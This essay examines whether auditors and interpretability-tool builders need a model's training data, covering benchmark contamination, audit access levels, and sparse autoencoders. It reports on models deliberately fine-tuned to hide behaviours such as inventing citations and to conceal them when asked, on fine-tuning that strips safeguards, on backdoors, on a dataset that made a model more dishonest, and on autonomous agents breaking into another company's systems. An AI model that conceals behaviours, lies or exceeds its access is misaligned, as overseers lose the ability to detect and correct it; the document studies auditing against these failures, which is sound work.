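# Whether understanding a model's training data requires training it from scratch

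## What there is to know about a model's training

A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and other people then adapt to many uses. Most of those discussed here are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its predictions. Training from scratch means starting with random weights instead of weights that somebody else has already trained.

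Few organisations train large models from scratch. Auditors, who check a model against some claim or standard, and tool builders, who write software for examining or controlling models, mostly work on models that other people made, so they did not choose the training data and often cannot see it. How much this handicaps them depends on what they want to find out. Making a model involves many decisions, so "how it was trained" covers several kinds of fact.

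### How a language model is made

The sequence is easiest to follow in a model whose developer has published nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two such models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

The Olmo team first collected 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters for spam addresses, length, odd symbols, repetition and language (they kept only English) removed 84.6% of these. Three rounds of deduplication, for exact copies, near copies and repeated passages, left 9.7 billion documents, about one in twenty-six of the original number. The team then used a small classifier to score each remaining document for "quality", which here means resemblance to the chatbot conversations and plain-language answers to questions that they had trained the classifier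 to prefer.

Preparing the data can leave records, including the blocklist, the filtering code, the classifier and the cleaned pool of text. The pool alone doesn't show what the filters removed. Language models also write some of the text. *DAVINCI-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts data processing into ten levels, numbered 0 to 9. The lower levels only gather, clean and select text, while from level 4 upward, language models rewrite or generate it. This practice is no longer marginal. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes a family of six models, four of which share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining.

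Next the developer decides how much of each source to use. The Olmo team trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, fitted a regression to predict test performance from the mixture, and chose the mixture with the best predicted result. They ran the first round on another group's web corpus because their own was not ready, and they expected the preferences to carry over. The final mix contains 409 billion tokens of program code from a pool of 137 billion, so the model trained on the code about three times.

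The K2 Team tested three candidate data mixes in models of 1.5 billion weights. The mix heaviest in instruction-style data scored best, averaging 40.5 over 13 benchmarks, against 36.6 for the mix heaviest in web text. But an extrapolation to 31 billion weights reversed the order, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mix and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one, so the team chose the web-heavy mix. Someone with the entire corpus could count the shares of web text and code in it, but could not learn from it why the team chose that mix or that another had scored better in the smaller models.

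The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, has its own training data. The K2 Team trained its tokenizer on 25.2 gigabytes of text, nearly a quarter of it Arabic, and added more JSON and Python after a first version handled them inefficiently. Olmo 3's tokenizer derives from one OpenAI made.

Pretraining comes next and takes most of the computing power. The model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens. The larger Olmo 3 model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion, and its whole training run would cost about $2.75 million at market rates. The developer sets the learning rate, the batch size, the order of the data and the random seed. The run produces logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through. *K2-Horizon* comes with 380 checkpoints across its six models.

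After initial pretraining, the Olmo team continued training the model in a midtraining stage on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, then on long documents. Midtraining is a form of continued pretraining, which developers also use in short runs to test a candidate dataset with little compute. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent, typically through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

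Small oversights at these stages can affect a model's behaviour. The K2 Team trained on 2.3 million recordings of a coding agent, and in every one the code was in a directory named /workspace. The model then looked for that directory even where it did not exist, and its pass rate on evaluations with a different layout fell by 40%. The cause is obvious from the recordings, but an outsider with only the model would see an agent that fails strangely on some machines.

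### Membership, composition, influence and process

Facts about a model's training fall into four groups. Membership is whether a given item was in the training data. Composition is what kinds of data the developer used and in what proportions. Influence is how the model would differ if the developer had left out or changed some of the data. Process is how the developer collected, filtered, ordered and trained on the data, and why they made those choices.

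A model that correctly answers a question from GSM8K, a benchmark (a standard test set) of school mathematics problems, may have the skill to solve it or may have trained on the question. The second possibility is called benchmark contamination, and some definitions of it are broader than others. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) separates exact contamination, where the same item is in both the training set and the test set, from syntactic contamination, where the two match after a transformation such as rephrasing. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds translations and derivative discussions. It says contamination can occur through scraped copies of the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials that walk through the solutions, fine-tuning sets built from similar questions, and deliberate inclusion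 to raise a score. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also counts any text close enough in meaning to point toward the answer. That seems too broad to be useful, since a good textbook chapter would qualify. It is cleaner to limit "contamination" to the items themselves and text derived from them, and to treat material that is merely similar as part of the training data's composition.

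Searching the training data can show whether it contained a benchmark's questions. The K2 Team looked for runs of eight tokens shared with benchmark items and found 5,218 matches with GSM8K's test questions in 966 documents. Such a search finds only text that fits its matching rule, and the team notes that it misses paraphrases and translations. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which documents a pair of open models, describes a check that also compares meaning. It removed only about 0.09% of the post-training samples, but those samples matched 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks checked. A contamination rate can therefore be tiny as a share of the training data even when the matches cover a sizeable share of a test.

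Even if a model's training data doesn't contain a test question, it may contain a great deal of similar text. The Olmo team took the 7,500 training examples of MATH, a different benchmark from GSM8K, and generated 100 new problems in the style of each, with solutions. A short training run on this material, mixed half and half with web text, raised the model's GSM8K score by 13.9 points. The comparison is with the model before the run, so the extra training may account for part of the gain.

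The influence of a portion *S* of a model's training data *D* is *s*(*D*) − *s*(*D* without *S*), where *s*(*D*) is the score the model would get if trained on *D*. Influence is sometimes large. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two copies of a 7-billion-weight model, one fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus six entire benchmarks repeated three times. The first scored 42.5 on average and the second 53.3, but both scored 77.5 on one of the six benchmarks, a set of competition problems.

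Ettinger and colleagues discovered that their midtraining data contained the whole GSM8K benchmark. They ran midtraining with and without the contaminated documents, and the model trained on the leaked questions scored slightly worse. They attribute this to a difference in format between the leaked questions and the test, an explanation they borrow from the developers of another open model. However, the team did not decontaminate the earlier pretraining data, so both models may have trained on the same questions there. Chance also affects the comparison, since the gains the team reports for merging two midtraining runs that differed only in random seed imply that those runs scored 1.3 points apart in mathematics. Still, the case shows that an item can be in the data and contribute nothing measurable to the score.

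The last question is whether and how the developer filtered benchmarks out of the training data. The K2 Team scanned for all 208 benchmarks in its registry but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results, deleting every document that contained one. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes removing only the matching passage and up to 200 characters on either side, then splitting the document there. The Olmo team filtered from midtraining onward, citing evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. All three developers could truthfully say they had decontaminated their data, but the K2 Team's filter would not protect an auditor who tested a K2 model on a benchmark outside the 18.

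### Degrees of openness

How much outsiders can learn about a model's training depends first on what the developer releases. With a closed model, they can only send queries. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that the replies may not come from the language model alone, since the product can include hidden instructions, filters and web search. A correct answer to a mathematics problem, for example, might have come from a search engine.

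An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or one of Meta's Llama models, has weights that anyone can download, but its developer withholds the training data. People often call these models open source, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers that label inaccurate for most of them. The formal definition of open source is also in dispute. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's standard accepts "sufficiently detailed data information" in place of the data.

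A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and code, and usually its checkpoints, though models described this way can fall short of that. The K2 Team does not redistribute the public datasets it used, so readers must get them from the original publishers, and the training mixes released with Olmo 3 are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled. Qin and colleagues argue that data and code are still not enough, because the reasons for a mixture and the experiments that failed usually stay private. In their comparison table, they give Olmo 3 no credit for disclosing negative results and their own model full credit. That is harsh on Olmo 3, whose documentation does report failures, including a formatting choice in trial data that lowered a GSM8K score from 49 to zero. But they are right to distinguish process from membership and composition, which are properties of a dataset,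 because process includes decisions that the dataset does not record.

### Four routes, and two people who might take them

One way to learn about a model's training is to read its documentation. Another is to inspect the data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) does this with a searchable index of web-scale text, and it flagged 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, as contaminated in one open corpus. A third way is to infer things about the data from the finished model's outputs or weights. Developers who hold all their own data also use this third method. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, for example, pairs its search of the data with a method that probes the trained model for traces of a benchmark.

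Researchers can also study the effects of training data by training a model themselves. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) presents a rule for selecting training text that appeared to beat random selection by 4.13 percentage points. To test whether leaked test questions explained the advantage, the researchers deleted every row of the source data that shared thirteen consecutive words with a benchmark, then trained models with 1.34 billion weights from scratch on what remained. The advantage shrank to 3.40 points. Anyone with an open corpus and enough money can run such an experiment without permission, but it produces a different model from the one under examination, so the findings may not transfer.

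Suppose a hospital asks an auditor to check a developer's claim that its model performs well on medical examination questions. Because the hospital cares about its patients, who don't appear in the test, the auditor has to judge whether the score would hold up on questions absent from the training data. The main difficulty is that the test questions may overlap with the training data to an unknown extent. Michaelov and colleagues say that the weights of an open-weight model are enough to evaluate it, but they later concede that such overlap can seriously confound evaluation.

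Someone might build a monitor that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and raises an alarm when they indicate a false statement. The monitor has to keep working after the developer's next round of post-training, so its builder needs to know which stage of training disturbs the signal. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes the way models use what they represent internally, shows the kind of material this requires. It covers six base models, three of which were included because their training data are known and their developers had released a checkpoint after each post-training stage. For Gemma 3 and Qwen3, two open-weight families in the same study, it could compare only the start of post-training with its end.

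Neither the auditor nor the tool builder made the model, but both can ask the developer, search whatever data is public and run tests on the model. The remaining question is whether they can learn everything they need to know about membership, composition, influence and process in these three ways, or whether some of it can be learned only by training a model from scratch.

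## Arguments about what an audit must have access to

The hospital's auditor could ask the developer for the training data, for an account of the training procedure, or for permission to query the model. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare what an auditor can learn from each. They also consider the model's "skeleton", which is its architecture and the arrangement of its components without the trained weights. They conclude that an auditor must at least be able to query the trained model, because nothing else establishes how it behaves.

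### Why the training data does not settle behaviour

The same data can produce models that behave differently. In an earlier post, *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that may or may not discriminate, depending on how the developer uses the data.

The technical name for this is underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could produce many models that perform about equally well on held-out data. Developers normally test models on such data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. The model they get then depends on choices that seemed not to matter, such as the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues varied such choices in pipelines for computer vision, medical imaging,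 language and health records. The resulting models performed similarly on held-out data but differently on stress tests, which measure how a model handles particular groups or changes in its inputs.

They distinguish this from defects that the data itself encourages. One classifier of skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous. Using the ink would help any model do well on those images, so an auditor might find the problem by looking through them. Looking through the data would not reveal a defect that appears only under some seeds.

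A description of the training procedure has the same limitation, but it can expose a questionable decision. Around 2017, one of the objectives in Facebook's news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the procedure might have made the company justify the weighting or drop it. That is plausible, though no one could have known from the weight alone which posts would benefit.

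Testing the trained model avoids underspecification because the auditor examines the same model that people will use. Cen and Alur compare black-box access, where the auditor can only send queries and read replies, to crash-testing a car. They compare access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component. They prefer black-box access as the minimum partly because it reveals few trade secrets and lets an auditor reuse the same test when the developer changes the architecture.

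### What queries can establish

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test. Let *f* be the model and *g*(*f*) a number that is zero or less when the model meets the requirement and positive when it does not. The auditor presumes that *g*(*f*) ≤ 0 and rejects this only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the developer has promised the hospital 90% accuracy on unfamiliar questions, *g*(*f*) is 0.9 minus the model's accuracy on such questions.

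That requirement does not refer to training, but to infer *g*(*f*) from a set of answers, the auditor has to assume that the developer did not train on the questions. The auditor can try to discover which questions were in the training data, or avoid the need to know by writing new ones. However, good medical questions are expensive to write, and a developer that hosts the model will receive them the first time the auditor uses them.

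Some requirements refer to training. Cen and Alur say that queries may not be enough to audit privacy or "unlearning", the removal of particular data's effects from a trained model.

They also point out that a developer does best to release as little as possible if the auditor presumes that its model complies, but has a reason to produce evidence if the auditor presumes that it doesn't. A hospital could apply this to benchmark contamination by treating a test score as inflated until the developer showed otherwise. The work of searching the data would then fall to the developer, which has access to it.

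Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries are too weak a tool for many audits. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs, so they can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that if evaluators see a model only after its release, the product's guardrails may hide what the model can do.

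With white-box access, auditors can use gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can also fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities, or read its activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could recover the user's politics from the model's activations, that would be better evidence against pandering than transcripts in which none appeared. But an auditor probably wouldn't get that result, since a capable model will probably represent what the user has just told it, whether or not it then panders.

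These techniques don't require the training data or reveal how the developer assembled it. Casper and colleagues say that evaluating data and methodology requires what they call outside-the-box access, which covers documents, code, data and internal test results. They expect this material to help auditors design tests, notice likely problems and trace known problems to a source. For example, if auditors learn that the people who rated a model's answers were unrepresentative, they know which social biases to test for. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including material related to child abuse, that others had overlooked.

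Despite the title of their paper, Casper and colleagues agree with Cen and Alur on much, including that queries are not always sufficient and reveal nothing about a developer's intentions. They differ on what the usual audit should look like. Cen and Alur think access to the entire pipeline is often unnecessary, because an audit tailored to each system can't be repeated on a large scale. Casper and colleagues worry that a superficial audit can do harm by creating unearned trust.

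Much of this disagreement comes from people having different audits in mind. Cen and Alur examine a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. These audits compare how often a tool selects members of different groups, which an auditor can estimate from a reasonable sample of queries. But a backdoor might appear in only one query out of a billion, so sampling is unlikely to find it.

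In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much the type of audit matters by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model these networks could see, how many queries they could make and how large they were. For one task, estimating the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, more queries and larger auditing networks cut the error by up to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

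The results were different when the auditor had to detect manipulation by a dishonest developer, who sometimes reported the model's response to some other input instead of its response to the auditor's query. Auditing networks did no better than guessing when they saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions, however many queries they made, but they improved as they saw more of its internals. This limits Cen and Alur's claim that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, since the guarantee holds only if the developer passes on the model's real answers. However, the audited models were tiny classifiers with five input features, and the researchers chose the false responses to be hard to detect.

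The last task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models. A detector's score was the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. Detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to activations scored 0.90, and detectors trained on only 100 transcripts but with access to one layer of activations scored 0.92. Access to deeper layers added very little. With full access and all the transcripts, detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. That drop matters for anyone building a monitor for false statements, because access to the model's internals did not prevent it.

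Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to training data or documentation, although they say their method could be extended to both. Their experiments also do not involve behaviours that a developer has deliberately hidden, which researchers study using test models such as those in AuditBench.

### What open weights can and cannot support

Michaelov and colleagues ask what researchers can validly infer from closed models and from open-weight ones. They identify three problems with closed models.

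A closed model can change while its name stays the same. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had a March and a June version in 2023, and scores on a test of identifying prime numbers differed by as much as 60% between a model's two versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

The credit assignment problem is that researchers can't tell which part of a product produced a result. Besides hidden instructions, filters and web search, a product may include a calculator. The developer also chooses the rule for picking each token from the model's probabilities, and rarely states it.

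The information restriction problem is that closed products return text rather than the probabilities many tests need. Suppose a story says that Marissa forgot her pillow on a camping trip and filled an old sweater with something instead. To test the model's understanding of the physical world, a researcher would compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves" and "water" as the next word. The researcher can't get these by asking a chatbot how likely each word is, because the figures it writes may not match the probabilities it computes. Its stated confidence in a medical diagnosis may be unreliable for the same reason.

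Michaelov and colleagues summarise their conclusions by research goal:

| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Generate candidate solutions that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only in principle, if researchers can overcome the versioning problem | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if they can also overcome the credit assignment problem | Yes |
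| Explain a model from its behaviour | Only in principle, if they can overcome all three problems | Yes |
| Explain a model from its internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; this may also require data or training code |

The last row is marked "sometimes" because questions about the role of training data often require the data itself, checkpoints, gradients or a combination of these. Several training runs with different seeds also strengthen the conclusions. The table applies this condition too narrowly by restricting it to internal mechanisms. Michaelov and colleagues count any attempt to attribute a behaviour to training data as explanation, and a researcher could make such an attempt entirely from outputs but would still need information about the data. The "yes" for evaluating an open-weight model also assumes no benchmark contamination.

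### The case for studying training

Even complete access to a finished model does not include its training history. In the conference paper *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that a science of AI has to study how models change during training. They distinguish what a model computes from why it came to compute that, and they think most research on models' internal mechanisms explains only the first.

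One example concerns neurons that respond to a single class of input. These neurons looked like a promising way to interpret neural networks until researchers found that they damaged performance. Researchers later explained this by showing that the neurons were left over from early training. Someone could have described them accurately from the finished weights without knowing why they were there.

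The paper also objects to the habit of patching models after training. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied without changing the bias in the model.

Biderman and colleagues propose to judge progress by whether researchers can predict the results of training, intervene during it, and finally design training that reliably produces the properties they want. Prediction already works well for loss, the standard measure of a language model's errors in predicting text, but less well for memorisation. Partly trained copies of a large model give better predictions of what it will memorise than fully trained smaller models do, but nobody has a good method for predicting which passages it will memorise.

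Intervening during training has had some success. Researchers noticed that language models develop an internal representation of syntax quite suddenly. They changed when this happened and confirmed that the representation led to a later jump in grammatical ability. A study of the finished model could at most have shown that the two occur together.

Researchers have made the least progress on designing training to produce a chosen behavior. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession in proportion to their actual share of it. Matching those proportions in the training images does not achieve this, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does. The developer knows the exact composition of the data but still can't predict what the model will do.

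Defenders of patching reply that companies are releasing models now and can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, but they blame reliance on them for many recurring failures, including jailbreaks. That claim is hard to assess because there is so little that anyone can yet do by design. Their argument is more convincing when the goal is to explain why a behaviour developed, since the finished model often contains too little of the information needed.

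### Whether each auditor must train a model

Auditors do not necessarily have to train models themselves. Biderman and colleagues say released checkpoints and datasets make the studies they want possible, and one team's training runs can serve many others. Somebody still has to train models that differ in a chosen respect, since no archive will contain every comparison researchers want. Auditors can then use the findings, with caution about whether they apply to the model being audited.

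Another proposal is to retrain the audited model itself. Cen and colleagues note that an auditor could recreate a system if given the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the trained one. But an auditor who has the data and procedure needed to repeat the run already knows most of what there is to know about membership, composition and process. Retraining without some of the data could still show how that data influenced the model. For a closed model, the auditor would have to guess at the data and would end up studying a different model.

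The same training data can produce models that behave differently. This underspecification is usually an argument against relying on the data alone, but it applies equally to a model that an auditor trains from the same data. Biderman and colleagues point out that even broad findings about a model can depend on the random seed. If a defect appears in 30% of training runs, there is about a one-in-three chance that it will appear in none of three reruns (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Three runs would cost over $8 million at the $2.75 million estimated for the larger Olmo 3 model, whereas the auditor could test the original model for the defect directly.

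Rerunning the training helps an auditor understand the pipeline. If the defect appears in every run, the data or the procedure probably encourages it, as the ink did in the skin-lesion images. If it appears in only some runs, chance played a part. This information is much more useful to a developer about to train the next model than to a hospital deciding whether to use the present one. The question of what a piece of data did is also somewhat ambiguous, because it can refer to the data's effect on this model or its typical effect over many runs.

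An auditor who could reproduce the original run exactly, including the seed and the order of the data, would avoid this problem. The rerun would produce the same model the auditor already had, so it would be useful for checking the developer's account of how they made the model.

### Behaviour, cause and conduct

An audit of a model's behaviour requires access to the model. It may also require access to the weights if the failures that matter are rare or the developer might tamper with the replies. Knowing the training data helps the auditor choose tests and avoid contaminated ones, but it is often not essential.

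An audit of causes needs more than the training data. The training recordings suggest why the K2 Team's coding agent looked for a /workspace directory that did not exist, but an auditor would want a model trained without the pattern in those recordings to confirm that it caused the failure.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, notes that an investigator who has the training data and checkpoints is typically the model's owner. A regulator called in afterwards typically has only the inputs, the outputs and whatever else the owner agrees to share. The paper counts training data as part of white-box access, but Casper and colleagues do not. Cen and Alur use the term for access to weights, training procedure and source code, but typically not data. So auditors who are said to have had "white-box access" may or may not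 have seen the training data.

An audit of conduct examines whether the developer acted responsibly and told the truth about it. If a developer claims to have removed a benchmark from its training data, auditors can check the claim by examining the filtering code, records and data, or by interviewing staff. Training another model can't show whether the developer removed the benchmark. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets unrestricted access to data, records, systems, property and personnel as the standard for a company's own auditors. Without some minimum level of access, they can offer only limited assurance.

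Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outside auditors should examine a company's practices as well as its models. They want auditors' access to training processes, governance records and staff to be proportional to the confidence the audit is supposed to provide. They define four levels of assurance and consider the top two infeasible for now. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

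Judging by one case, current practice falls far short of this. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues, was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The investigators could not query the main model involved, although Cen and Alur consider query access the minimum an auditor needs.

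## Trials of audits and tools on models whose training is known

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by trying it on a model with a known defect, which they usually have to introduce themselves. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and rarely discloses it when asked.

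### Finding a hidden behaviour without the training data

The researchers trained four models to have each behaviour, one for each combination of training methods. They implanted the behaviour using either synthetic documents that describe it or conversation transcripts that demonstrate it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to disclose it.

The auditor was also a language model, and it investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. Every set allowed it to chat with the model, and most included one other tool. The auditor made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any of them matched the implanted behaviour.

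With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best black-box tool, in which a second language model writes varied inputs, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools helped less, and only on some models. When the researchers had used the weaker method to prevent disclosure, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% on models trained on transcripts. When they had used the stronger method, the auditor's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

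The auditor sometimes succeeded without seeing any training data, but its success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents with the weaker method, and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on transcripts with the stronger method. The best tool overall succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

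An auditor who knew which kind of training a developer had used could therefore choose a better tool. The developer could disclose this in a sentence without releasing any data. An auditor who didn't know could try every tool, but some tools lower the success rate. One white-box tool, meant to make models more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3% because the models often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating those faults.

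Real audits may well be harder. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's representations, so behaviours that develop more diffusely may be harder to find. The auditor also knew that every model had something to find, and it faced no penalty for wrong guesses. No configuration included the training data, so the experiment can't show how much the data would have helped.

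### Auditing the fine-tuning data

Companies' fine-tuning services, where customers upload their own data to adapt a company's model, provide better evidence on that question. A malicious customer can use the service to remove the model's safeguards, even with examples that each look harmless. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had a language model audit eight harmful fine-tuned models and five benign ones, 20 times each, and give a risk score from 0 to 10 in each audit. They then varied what the auditor could use. The false-positive rate is the share of audits of benign models that raise an alarm.

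| What the auditor could use | Harmful models detected at 1% false positives | At 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Both | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Both, plus a standard test of harmful requests | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Both, plus a version of that test adapted to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including summaries of the whole dataset | 56.2% | 60.1% |

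Access to the data was much more useful than access to the model. It was most useful when the auditor could spot a suspicious pattern in the data and then test the model for its effect. Casper and colleagues expected this when they argued that auditors should see more than the model.

The exact percentages are less reliable. Each configuration had only 100 audits of benign models, so a 1% false-positive rate means one false alarm. In one configuration, the detection rate rose from 4.2% to 59.5% when the allowed false-positive rate rose from 1% to 5%. The gap between data and queries is large at both thresholds, but a few more benign datasets could easily change the ranking of the better configurations.

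Differences between the tasks help explain why queries alone detected 1.4% of harmful models here, while chat alone succeeded 35.5% of the time in AuditBench. An AuditBench auditor has to work out what is wrong with a model, while Egler and colleagues asked whether anything was wrong at all and counted false alarms against the auditor. Several of their harmful models also behaved normally unless a user wrote to them in a particular way. The hospital's auditor is closer to the situation Egler and colleagues tested, because the auditor doesn't know whether the developer's model has a defect.

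Some methods are meant to work without the training data. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) presents a way to look for poisoned fine-tuning data by comparing a model with its base model. The auditor needs a list of candidate tasks, and the method assumes that the poisoned task is on it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a suspect model on a dataset that resembles the behaviour the auditor is worried about. It is unclear how close the resemblance must be, and the method's error rates are unknown. Both methods rely on a guess about the data, which is a problem if the auditor has no idea what to guess.

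### Whether reading the data is enough

Auditors who have the training data may still fail to predict its effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills, to which it had complete access, and found after deployment that the dataset had made the model more dishonest.

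To study such cases, Ye and colleagues built a system that searches for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. It found 6,575 of them, covering eight behaviours. The team then asked machine-learning researchers to read 64 datasets, some more surprising than others, and predict a behaviour that each would induce. The participants were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A frontier language model was right in 86%. The participants' result is close enough to chance to suggest that people can't reliably predict a dataset's effects by reading it, though they might do better on data that nobody had selected for its surprising effects.

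In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similar problem. They had to estimate the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a type of failure, such as sycophancy, significantly more common. Frontier models that answered directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

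The researchers' own method scored 0.80. A language model reads the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A regression then combines these ratings with how often the target model already shows the failure and how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs. Chen and colleagues fitted the regression to the results of fine-tuning 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones. The method can therefore predict how data will affect a model without training that model, but it needs results from training other models. The experiments measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not match how the models behave in conversation.

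All this evidence concerns fine-tuning datasets, which are small. Chen and colleagues gave their forecaster 1,000 examples to search, and the datasets in Ye and colleagues' collection have about 150 each. Nobody could read trillions of tokens of pretraining data in the same way.

### Sparse autoencoders

Tool builders may need less knowledge of training than auditors do. Someone building a monitor that reads a model's activations might start with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks activations into parts that people can interpret. A model's activations at a given point are a list of numbers, *x*, and each number typically plays a part in representing many unrelated concepts. The autoencoder converts *x* into a longer list, *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to reconstruct *x* from *z*:

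*z* = σ(*xW*ₑ + *b*ₑ), *x̂* = *zW*_d + *b*_d

Here *x̂* is the reconstruction, the *W*s and *b*s are learned weights, and the function σ sets most entries to zero. One common σ keeps only the *k* largest entries. Each entry of *z* is called a feature, and researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3.1 8B autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which it uses at most 80 at a time.

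To train an autoencoder, the builder runs the model on a large amount of text and saves the activations. The text doesn't have to be the model's training data. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early example, used the Pile, a public corpus, and needed less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

Cho and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar text would give unreliable features. They had each model generate its own corpus, mostly of about 100 million tokens, from only the marker that begins a text. They then trained two autoencoders on each corpus with different random seeds, paired their features, and counted a pair as shared if the two pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of features were shared when the autoencoders were trained on the model's own text, compared with 22%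 for two datasets of instructions and answers, and 13% for a third. These datasets were unfamiliar to Pythia because it had not been trained to follow instructions.

Ordinary web text did no worse than the generated text. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data Meta has not released, the shared proportion was 10.7% with the Pile, 9.4% with FineWeb (another public corpus) and 9.1% with the model's own text. The choice of corpus seems to matter little as long as the text is varied and of a kind the model was trained on.

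The random seed has a much larger effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B using the same text and different seeds, and only 30% of the features were shared. Having the original training data would not remove this variation. Using more text, which a builder can get without the developer's help, might reduce it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features become more reproducible with more activations, even though an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with far fewer.

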